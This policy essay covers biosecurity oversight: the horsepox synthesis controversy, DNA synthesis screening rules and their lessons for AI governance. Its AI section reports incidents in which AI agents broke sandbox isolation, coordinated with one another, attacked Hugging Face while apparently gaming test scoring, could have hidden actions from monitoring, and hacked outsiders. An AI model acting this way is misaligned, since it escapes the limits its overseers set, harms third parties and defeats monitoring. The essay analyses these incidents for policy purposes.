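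The *PLOS ONE* committee came closest to judging the global risk, since its members had to consider whether the paper could help someone make smallpox. They decided that it contained no new information specifically enabling this. But they reviewed the paper after the experiment had succeeded and the public knew about it. The publisher did not release their deliberations, so outsiders can't tell how they weighed the harm of an epidemic. Nobody with the power to stop the experiment had asked whether its benefits justified a risk to the whole world.

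Journals are a weak safeguard because authors can keep submitting a paper to other journals until one accepts it. If five journals decide independently and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing the paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

Scientists face a similar problem when they decide what to work on. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the 2017 synthesis was an example of the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when any one of many people could take a step alone and they disagree about whether it is wise. Whether the step is taken then depends on the most optimistic person, who is more likely than the others to have misjudged it.

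The idea applies better to the journals than to the scientists. Most other laboratories had no reason to want horsepox, so few are likely to have considered making it and decided against it because of the risk. Giving every reviewer a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic reviewer could block useful research.

### Was the vaccine worth it?

Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, was the most persistent critic. In Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), he called the work "all risk and no reward". The US was already stockpiling a newer vaccine, Imvamune, which doesn't have the old vaccine's heart risks and is safe enough for people with weakened immune systems. In 2017, the government signed a contract worth up to $532 million for as many as 132 million more doses.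 Koblentz therefore thought it unlikely that anyone would pay to develop a competitor. Noyce and Evans replied that experts disagreed about whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine, and that it made sense to explore alternatives before the stockpiles needed replacing.

A horsepox vaccine probably would not have saved many more lives than Imvamune. The old smallpox vaccine would kill one or two people per million, so if an outbreak led governments to vaccinate 100 million people, 100 to 200 of them would die from the vaccine. A safer vaccine would be well worth having, but Imvamune had already removed much of that risk.

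Later events mostly support Koblentz on this point. Mpox, a related disease, spread around the world from 2022, and by the end of 2024 countries had reported almost 125,000 confirmed cases. Demand for these vaccines was therefore higher than a critic in 2018 would have expected, but health authorities had other vaccines. WHO's *Progress reports* records that WHO approved Imvamune, under its technical name MVA-BN, for international purchase in September 2024, and authorised another vaccine for emergency use two months after declaring an mpox emergency that August.

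The group also pointed to wider benefits, such as using modified poxviruses against cancer. These may turn out to be important, but they support the technique in general, which the group could have developed on a virus less closely related to smallpox.

### Did it bring smallpox closer?

Noyce and Evans argue that the poliovirus synthesis had already shown in 2002 that synthesizing a virus was feasible, and that talented scientists don't need a blueprint. They also say that such work is still hard and takes advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. According to Nautilus' *The Case for More Pox Research*, DiEuliis and Gronvall concluded in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (2018) that the horsepox work would not substantially raise biosecurity risks, especially from inexperienced people.

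Critics replied that the group had solved new problems. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on WHO's smallpox committee, said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do. Evans had told WHO that his experiment was "a stark demonstration" that someone could do the same with smallpox. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the paper revealed nothing important. Inglesby added that proving the danger doesn't justify such an experiment, because scientists could use the same argument to justify creating almost any new risk.

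How much the paper helped probably depends on the reader. A beginner would lack the tacit knowledge to use it, and a leading poxvirus laboratory could probably have managed without it. It would be most useful to people in between, such as trained virologists in a state weapons program who were unsure whether a long and expensive project would succeed. Nobody knows how many such people want smallpox, so the added risk is hard to estimate, though it was probably small.

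A small added risk can matter because the possible harm is so large. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century, and WHO's advisers noted in 2015 that none of the roughly 3.6 billion people under 40 had been vaccinated. If the paper raised the chance of an epidemic by one in 100,000, and the epidemic killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a weak case for the vaccine was not enough to justify even a small added risk.

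No one has reported a synthesis of smallpox in the nearly nine years since publication, but that is weak evidence, because the period is short and a secret program would not announce its success.

### What has changed

The horsepox case might happen much the same way today, because even the 2026 US policy would not have stopped a private company from paying a Canadian university to synthesise the virus. *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (Epstein, 2023) uses horsepox as an example of this gap. Tonix later synthesised vaccinia, the virus in traditional smallpox vaccines, and hardly anyone noticed, according to Koblentz in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*.

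The technology has also become more common. Noyce and Evans estimated in 2018 that the cost of making genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. Public health has benefited. WHO's smallpox committee noted in 2021 that scientists in one country had rebuilt the COVID-19 virus from its published sequence before that country reported its first case, which helped speed up work on tests and vaccines. A general ban on synthesising viruses would therefore block valuable public health work.

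Evans's group copied an existing natural genome, but in September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California reported using AI models to design new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses. The researchers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the models' training data. The designed viruses were also very simple, with genomes about a fortieth the size of horsepox's, so the result is not evidence that AI can design anything like smallpox.

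But it does expose another weakness in the smallpox rules. WHO's 20 percent limit works by comparing DNA with a known genome, and a newly designed virus may have no close match. There would also be no stock to lock up or inspect. The designers still had to turn their files into physical DNA, and most laboratories buy at least some of their DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check what a customer is ordering.

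## Screening of orders for synthetic DNA

Screening means that a supplier of synthetic DNA checks each order and the customer who placed it before shipping. Suppliers have mostly done this voluntarily. In November 2026, the US government announced that scientists with federal research funding will have to buy from suppliers that screen.

### How it works

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, and biologists write each kind as a letter. A customer sends the sequence of letters to a supplier, usually through a website, and the supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Many suppliers also make RNA, a similar molecule, and policy documents call both nucleic acids.

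A supplier that screens its orders goes through roughly these steps:

1. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is, whether the institution and address are real, and whether the customer is on a government sanctions list.
3. If either check raises a concern, an expert looks at the order and may ask the customer what it is for. The expert then approves or refuses it. If the doubts remain, the supplier can contact the FBI or another authority.

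Most flagged orders are legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and tests need pieces of dangerous pathogens. These pathogens also share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match may not indicate a threat. Suppose a supplier gets a million orders a year, of which one is malicious, and its software flags 1 percent. Its experts would have to review 10,000 orders to find the malicious one. At half an hour each, the reviews would occupy nearly three full-time staff.

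Suppliers also disagree about what to flag. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that companies draw up their lists independently, so two of them may treat the same order differently. In 2010 the US government recommended flagging sequences unique to regulated pathogens and toxins. In 2023 it added harmful sequences from unregulated organisms, and in 2024 it decided to leave out sequences with no known role in causing harm. Leaving these out reduces false alarms, but it relies on biologists knowing what each gene does.

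Customer screening works best against buyers the DNA supplier doesn't know. An insider at a respected laboratory would probably pass, as would a legitimate group with a questionable project, such as the group that reconstructed the horsepox virus.

### Why suppliers are a chokepoint

Governments can no longer keep the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses secret. But ordering DNA is cheaper for most laboratories than making it, so many projects that start from a sequence involve an order to a supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls suppliers one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and actual biological capability.

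Suppliers are a weaker chokepoint for synthetic DNA than for the most advanced computing chips, because hundreds of companies sell the DNA and only a handful make the chips. Some laboratories also own machines that make DNA. Screening does nothing to stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a freezer.

### The industry's own rules

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to a few companies in the early 2000s. After the anthrax letters, the American supplier Blue Heron Biotech tested software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. But many other suppliers screened only some orders or none at all. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London.

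That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to prevent misuse and to influence any regulation. They wanted to influence regulation because they thought a 2004 US law on smallpox was so badly drafted that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to a crime. They worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

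In 2009, the industry argued openly about how much screening to pay for. A group of German firms had drafted a code under which experts would review worrying matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper automatic check of orders against a fixed list. Critics said this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. That November, they and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol included expert review. So pressure from other companies can keep standards from falling, at least in a small industry where the main firms know one another.

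The US government followed in October 2010 with HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, which advised suppliers to check both sequences and customers, keep records for eight years, and contact the FBI about concerns they could not resolve. The guidance was voluntary, partly because officials wanted something they could update more easily than a law, but they did not finish an update until October 2023.

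### How much of the market screens?

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, has long estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which is not the same as 80 percent of companies. In 2015, the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American research organisation, found that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was widespread.

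*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure, with only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, or about 10 percent, having screening that outsiders can identify from public information. Both figures could be right if a few large companies do most of the business. Some of the other suppliers may also screen without saying so publicly.

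Even if the 80 percent figure is accurate, it describes the chance that a typical order goes to a company that screens. Someone with bad intentions can look for a company that doesn't, so high coverage is more useful against people who are careless or in a hurry.

Keeping the names of lax suppliers secret makes it harder for someone who wants to avoid screening to find one. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list this among the goals of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds work on screening. Other goals are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for 90 percent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. The secrecy makes sense, but it also makes it harder for customers and the public to put pressure on lax suppliers.

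### Careful firms and their rivals

A supplier that screens orders has to pay for software and expert staff, delays some orders, and occasionally refuses one. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), the head of a DNA company points out that a rival that doesn't screen may win the order. He calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system".

Screening creates a free-rider problem. If it prevents an attack, everyone benefits, including suppliers that never paid for it. Companies have some reason to want screening, because a disaster involving ordered DNA would probably damage the whole industry, but each would still prefer that the others paid. The problem has grown as DNA has become cheaper. Software can check more orders at little extra cost, but an expert's time costs about as much as before, so it takes up a larger share of the price.

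Free software can do part of the screening. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT in 2019, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, so customers don't have to reveal their designs and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva offers another free tool. But suppliers still have to pay people to investigate the matches.

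A legal requirement to screen would remove much of the advantage of not screening, which is why many suppliers have asked for one. They also have a commercial interest in it, since large companies that already screen would gain if smaller competitors had to do so too. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) warn in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that regulation could entrench these companies. Governments could reduce that risk by publishing clear standards and encouraging a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

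### What tests have found

In a test reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in screening. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium said its members had screened the orders correctly and called the study misleading, because the suppliers knew that the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at MIT. Zakaria and colleagues, however, describe the customer as a fictitious organisation without a laboratory. If the consortium is right, the test shows less about whether an unknown customer could obtain the DNA, but it also suggests that suppliers give a lot of weight to a customer's ties to a prestigious institution.

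In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and several DNA companies reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned protein sequences had evaded screening software, and that the patched software flagged 97 percent of the harmful orders in a second test. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the team ran its tests on computers and did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Developers had distributed the fixes before the paper came out. This is a good example of how to handle such a flaw, but it worked because the people who found it wanted to fix it. Somebody also has to pay for the next patch and make sure that suppliers install it.

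Monrad and colleagues write that recent advances have made checks on gene-length DNA insufficient on their own, and that screening may turn out less robust than they had hoped. Their organisation has promoted screening for years, so this admission deserves some weight. The organisation is still funding better screening software, but it has also started work on other points of control, such as automated laboratories and companies that do research for hire.

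### The 2024 framework and its cancellation

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity proposed in December 2006 that federally funded scientists should have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The government did not try this until October 2023, when President Biden included it in an executive order on AI.

The resulting framework came out in April 2024, and the White House revised it that September. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. From October 2026, they would screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and look for a wider range of harmful sequences. Suppliers could declare that they complied, because nobody had yet set up a way to check their claims.

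President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the responsible agencies had produced standards and tests. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, according to Epstein and colleagues, some American researchers were unsure whether even the voluntary guidance of 2023 still applied.

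Screening continued during the gap because large suppliers had their own protocol. But companies deciding whether to invest in screening had just seen the government announce a requirement and then cancel it.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The rules take effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

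To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has tested. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run surprise tests that simulate a malicious customer. The screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

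The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework dealt with who could buy one. Under NSTM-6, a new machine must also block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their staff buy.

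The most important change from 2024 is that NIST will test the screening instead of relying on suppliers' claims. Drew Endy, who had criticised the horsepox paper, called this real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague.

### What the policy leaves out

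NSTM-6 doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to start screening, and it is the obvious choice for someone who wants to avoid being screened.

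It also applies only to new benchtop machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries about the many machines already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full-time on making such machines secure.

A third weakness is that the work may not be funded. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list and test the screening systems in less than a year, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the requirement or let suppliers vouch for themselves again. This is a real risk because NIST had not finished similar tasks under Biden's order when Trump revoked it, 15 months after it was issued.

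Finally, a future president could cancel NSTM-6 as easily as Trump cancelled the 2024 framework. A law would be harder to undo.

### Bills in Congress

A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), would close the largest gap. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January. It would apply to everyone who sells synthetic nucleic acids, or the machines that make them, to people in the United States, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. It would also audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

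The bill also tries to limit the burden on ordinary science. Universities and other institutions with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. The bill would also set up a confidential system for comparing worrying orders placed with different suppliers, a comparison no company can make alone.

The other main proposal is H.R. 10197, a House bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, which ChinaTalk describes as narrower. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill.

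Since 2022, California has required its state university system to adopt guidance on buying from suppliers with safeguards, and its legislature has considered a broader bill this year. In 2021, Maryland's legislature considered a bill on certifying suppliers, but the sponsors withdrew it after a technology trade group argued that the federal government should handle this.

### Rules in other countries

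No government required screening as of early 2023, according to *Safety by design*. Several have since moved toward requiring it, but so far they have mostly issued proposals and advice.

| Place | Measure | Whom it covers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
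| European Union | Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Suppliers and users, voluntarily | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, including private ones | Stalled |
| China | No national screening policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily | No change known |

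The European proposal is the most ambitious. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their annual worldwide revenue. For a large company, that fine could far exceed the damages in the Senate bill. In New Zealand, screening is part of a wider bill on gene technology, and a dispute over genetically modified organisms has held up the whole bill.

China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Some of the largest, including BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and say that they screen. It is encouraging that they joined without a national law, but their membership is little evidence of whether smaller suppliers screen. ChinaTalk suggests putting screening on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI, since both governments would have to give up little and neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

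In parts of the world, the main obstacle to screening is a lack of rules, not opposition to them. The Geneva initiative interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who said their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues argue that such suppliers should be able to start with basic checks, because demanding the most advanced screening might lead them to do nothing.

US rules can reach some foreign suppliers even without an agreement. Buyers in the US account for about 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think binding US requirements could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That seems plausible for ordinary orders, but a malicious buyer would be drawn to suppliers the requirements don't reach, just as they would be to those outside the consortium's 80 percent.

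### Seventeen years of voluntary screening

The voluntary system's clearest achievement was to show that screening is practical. Companies developed a common protocol, a shared database of regulated pathogens and expertise in judging suspicious orders, which governments could then borrow. NSTM-6 includes checks on sequences and customers, eight-year record-keeping and reports to the authorities, all of which had appeared in the consortium's 2009 protocol or the 2010 US guidance.

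It is much harder to say whether voluntary screening prevented any attacks. No attack with ordered DNA has come to light, but few people are likely to have tried one, and those who did would have needed the skills to use what they bought. The best evidence would be a record of how many orders suppliers refused, how many they reported and what investigators then found, but neither the consortium nor the US government regularly publishes these figures. Screening probably deterred some people who would have tried an easy purchase, but that is a guess.

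The voluntary system did not spread to the rest of the market. After 17 years, most suppliers still have no screening that outsiders can identify, and companies that do screen still disagree about what to flag. The system may also have made governments less eager to regulate, since officials could point to an industry that seemed to be managing the problem. But there is little sign that Congress would have passed a law in 2010 without the consortium.

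Demonstrations of the danger did not persuade the government to make screening compulsory. The synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and the order for smallpox DNA in 2006 led to committees and advice. The synthesis of horsepox contributed to a review of the guidance in 2018, which soon stalled. Officials resumed the review during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the resulting guidance was still voluntary.

Federal action on screening increased with concern about AI. The first screening requirement tied to federal funding was part of Biden's executive order on AI, and Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their count includes letters and bills that led to no policy, so it measures attention more than results. They also attribute the increase to the pandemic, intelligence reports about foreign weapons programs and the industry's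 support.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening compulsory. They warned that AI may erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of reach, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The proposal would cost the AI companies fairly little, since DNA suppliers would pay for most of the screening. This isn't a reason to reject it, but Congress shouldn't treat screening as a substitute for safeguards on the AI models themselves.

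Governments began to require screening mainly because they feared what AI would make possible, before anyone was known to have used ordered DNA in an attack. The American rules on access to dangerous pathogens, by contrast, followed a mail-order purchase of plague bacteria and the anthrax letters.

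## How far the biological record applies to AI

AI companies and governments have tried rough counterparts of most biological controls. Nearly all of these attempts date from 2026, so they have a far shorter record than the biological rules. AI also differs from pathogens in ways that make some biological rules easier to copy and others harder.

### A pledge without enforcement

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's new term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord fits on one page. Each company agreed to set up four checks:

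1. Internal controls monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor assesses whether the controls really work.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes the company act on them.

Like the BWC, the accord relies on promises. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". Unlike the BWC, it provides for auditors, but each company hires its own. The British agriculture ministry had a similar conflict of interest at Pirbright, where it inspected laboratories whose work it also paid for. Such an auditor can help an honest company find its mistakes, but gives outsiders little reason to believe a company that claims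 to have made none.

The companies met officials on 3 December and set some dates. Each should have its internal team and auditor by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The accord has produced little more than a timetable so far, but this is still quicker than the BWC, whose members took 14 years to agree on annual reports.

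The US government also has a voluntary system, which Trump ordered in June, for examining the most advanced models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that officials had not published the rules. The next month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for their release, partly because Congress was working on its own rules. Members of the Australia Group, by contrast, publish their guidelines and control lists, although the group's secrecy about licence refusals has made its controls almost impossible to evaluate.

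### Rules that a company writes for itself

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, defined "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

In February 2026, the company dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The promise was easy to keep in 2023, when models were much weaker, and became harder to keep as they improved and rivals stayed close. The scientists who observed the Asilomar moratorium never faced that pressure, because it lasted only seven months and there was little money to lose.

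*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the dropped promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists may be accurate. Anthropic has sometimes chosen caution even when it cost money, but it has kept the right to choose differently next time, so other people can't rely on its caution as they could on a rule.

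The company also sets its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), it has updated its thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company judged that it had completed a goal it had set itself in February. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its filters against biological weapons, and had compared the results with those of outsiders who were offered rewards for finding them.

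Changing a threshold can be sensible. NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules as evidence came in, but unlike Anthropic, it was not selling the products of the research. To its credit, Anthropic publishes its old goals alongside the changes, so outsiders can see when it has lowered a standard and ask why.

### Training pauses

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October.

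Anthropic's delay did not follow an incident. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and to protect its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it works. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

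These pauses are short compared with the halts in biology.

| Halt | Length | Who decided when to resume | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | About seven months | The scientists | Experiments that seemed less risky |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | About a year | The researchers | Other flu research |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Three years | The US government | Ten exempted projects and privately funded work |
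| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* | OpenAI | Tests of its own containment |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Smaller research projects and existing products |

In four of the five cases, the people who wanted to resume the work decided when it was safe. Outsiders also have trouble checking the two AI pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. But the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock market listing documents, where false statements carry legal penalties. This provides a modest form of verification that Asilomar's scientists did not offer.

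Short pauses can still be useful if they have a specific purpose. Asilomar gave scientists time to write containment rules, and OpenAI used its 11 days to find and repair flaws. The bigger disagreement is about whether weeks are nearly enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it would probably require an international agreement, and he wants developers to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

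The biological record offers Lifland little encouragement, because even the longest halt in the table lasted only three years.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An instructive accident in the AI industry began on 11 July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the test would score them.

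Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. The victim noticed before the developer did, just as farmers noticed sick cattle before anyone at Pirbright reported a leak. OpenAI and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research all published reports on 26 August.

This was fast and open by the standards of biology. Outside scientists waited 13 years to investigate the Sverdlovsk anthrax release on site, and WHO is still waiting for Russian data about the death in Irkutsk. But the incident may have been publicized largely because the victim was a well-known company that could speak for itself. An accident that stayed inside OpenAI's systems might never have become public.

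OpenAI also reviewed its models' activity beyond the Hugging Face attack and, by late October, had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

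Companies and their critics still disagree about what causes such accidents. After Claude models had hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that statement. The dispute resembles the one about human error in laboratories, where an investigator can blame the technician who made a mistake or the system that let one mistake release a pathogen. With AI, the fault may also lie in the model itself, and a company has an interest in preferring the explanation that implies a cheaper fix.

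The case for compulsory accident reporting is stronger for AI than for biology. People who count laboratory accidents can't know how much work was done in total, but an AI developer can record every run of every agent. It could therefore publish the number of serious incidents and near misses per million runs. The main obstacle to reporting, as in laboratories, is fear of blame. The US Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies, which may make their lawyers cautious about what the companies disclose voluntarily. Some protection for those who report their own mistakes, as in aviation, could help.

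### Chips as a chokepoint

Advanced chips are the closest AI counterpart to fermenters and synthetic DNA. Few companies can make them, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. The controls have not stopped all smuggling. According to a headline in Folha de Pernambuco, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to the US Senate that smugglers obtained some of the company's chips.

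The effect of the chip controls is as hard to measure as that of the Australia Group's controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. The chip controls were in force at the time, so they did not preserve a large American lead. But without them, China might have caught up sooner or overtaken the United States.

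Controls on chips, like those on Iraq's fermenters, can delay a competitor and raise its costs without stopping it, so this part of the biological record applies well to AI. But chip controls can't do anything about a finished model that someone has already copied.

### Arguments for and against borrowing

Abiri, a law professor, makes a general case for keeping safeguards on dual-use technology and criticises governments that drop safety rules to win a race. He argues that because AI is software and spreads quickly, dropping the rules gains a country a lead of a few months and makes everyone less safe, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. This is a good argument against expecting much from speed, but a weaker one for thinking that a country loses little by slowing down, since a country that can lose its lead in months could also fall behind in months.

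Several proposals resemble biological rules more closely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to release a model's weights only as openly as its demonstrated safety justifies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles that Amodei wants the US Congress to adopt:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
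- The government, or auditors it has approved, would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
- Security and safety standards would rise with a model's capabilities.

The last principle resembles the idea behind biosafety levels. The evaluators would have far better access than chemical weapons inspectors, who may see an ordinary plant once in 25 years. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

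The main published objection is that controls on access are the wrong model for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient enough to withstand misuse, whoever has the models. In biology, that would mean vaccines, disease surveillance and DNA screening. The two approaches are largely compatible, and governments have used both against disease. But resilience takes time to build, and delaying access is one way to get that time.

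American officials object instead that rules would let China win. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". No similar argument was persuasive in biology, partly because the country that kept its word lost little. The Soviet Union cheated on the BWC for nearly 20 years, but the United States had nuclear weapons and remained secure. A country that kept an AI agreement while its rival cheated might fall behind in a technology it cared about much more than biological weapons.

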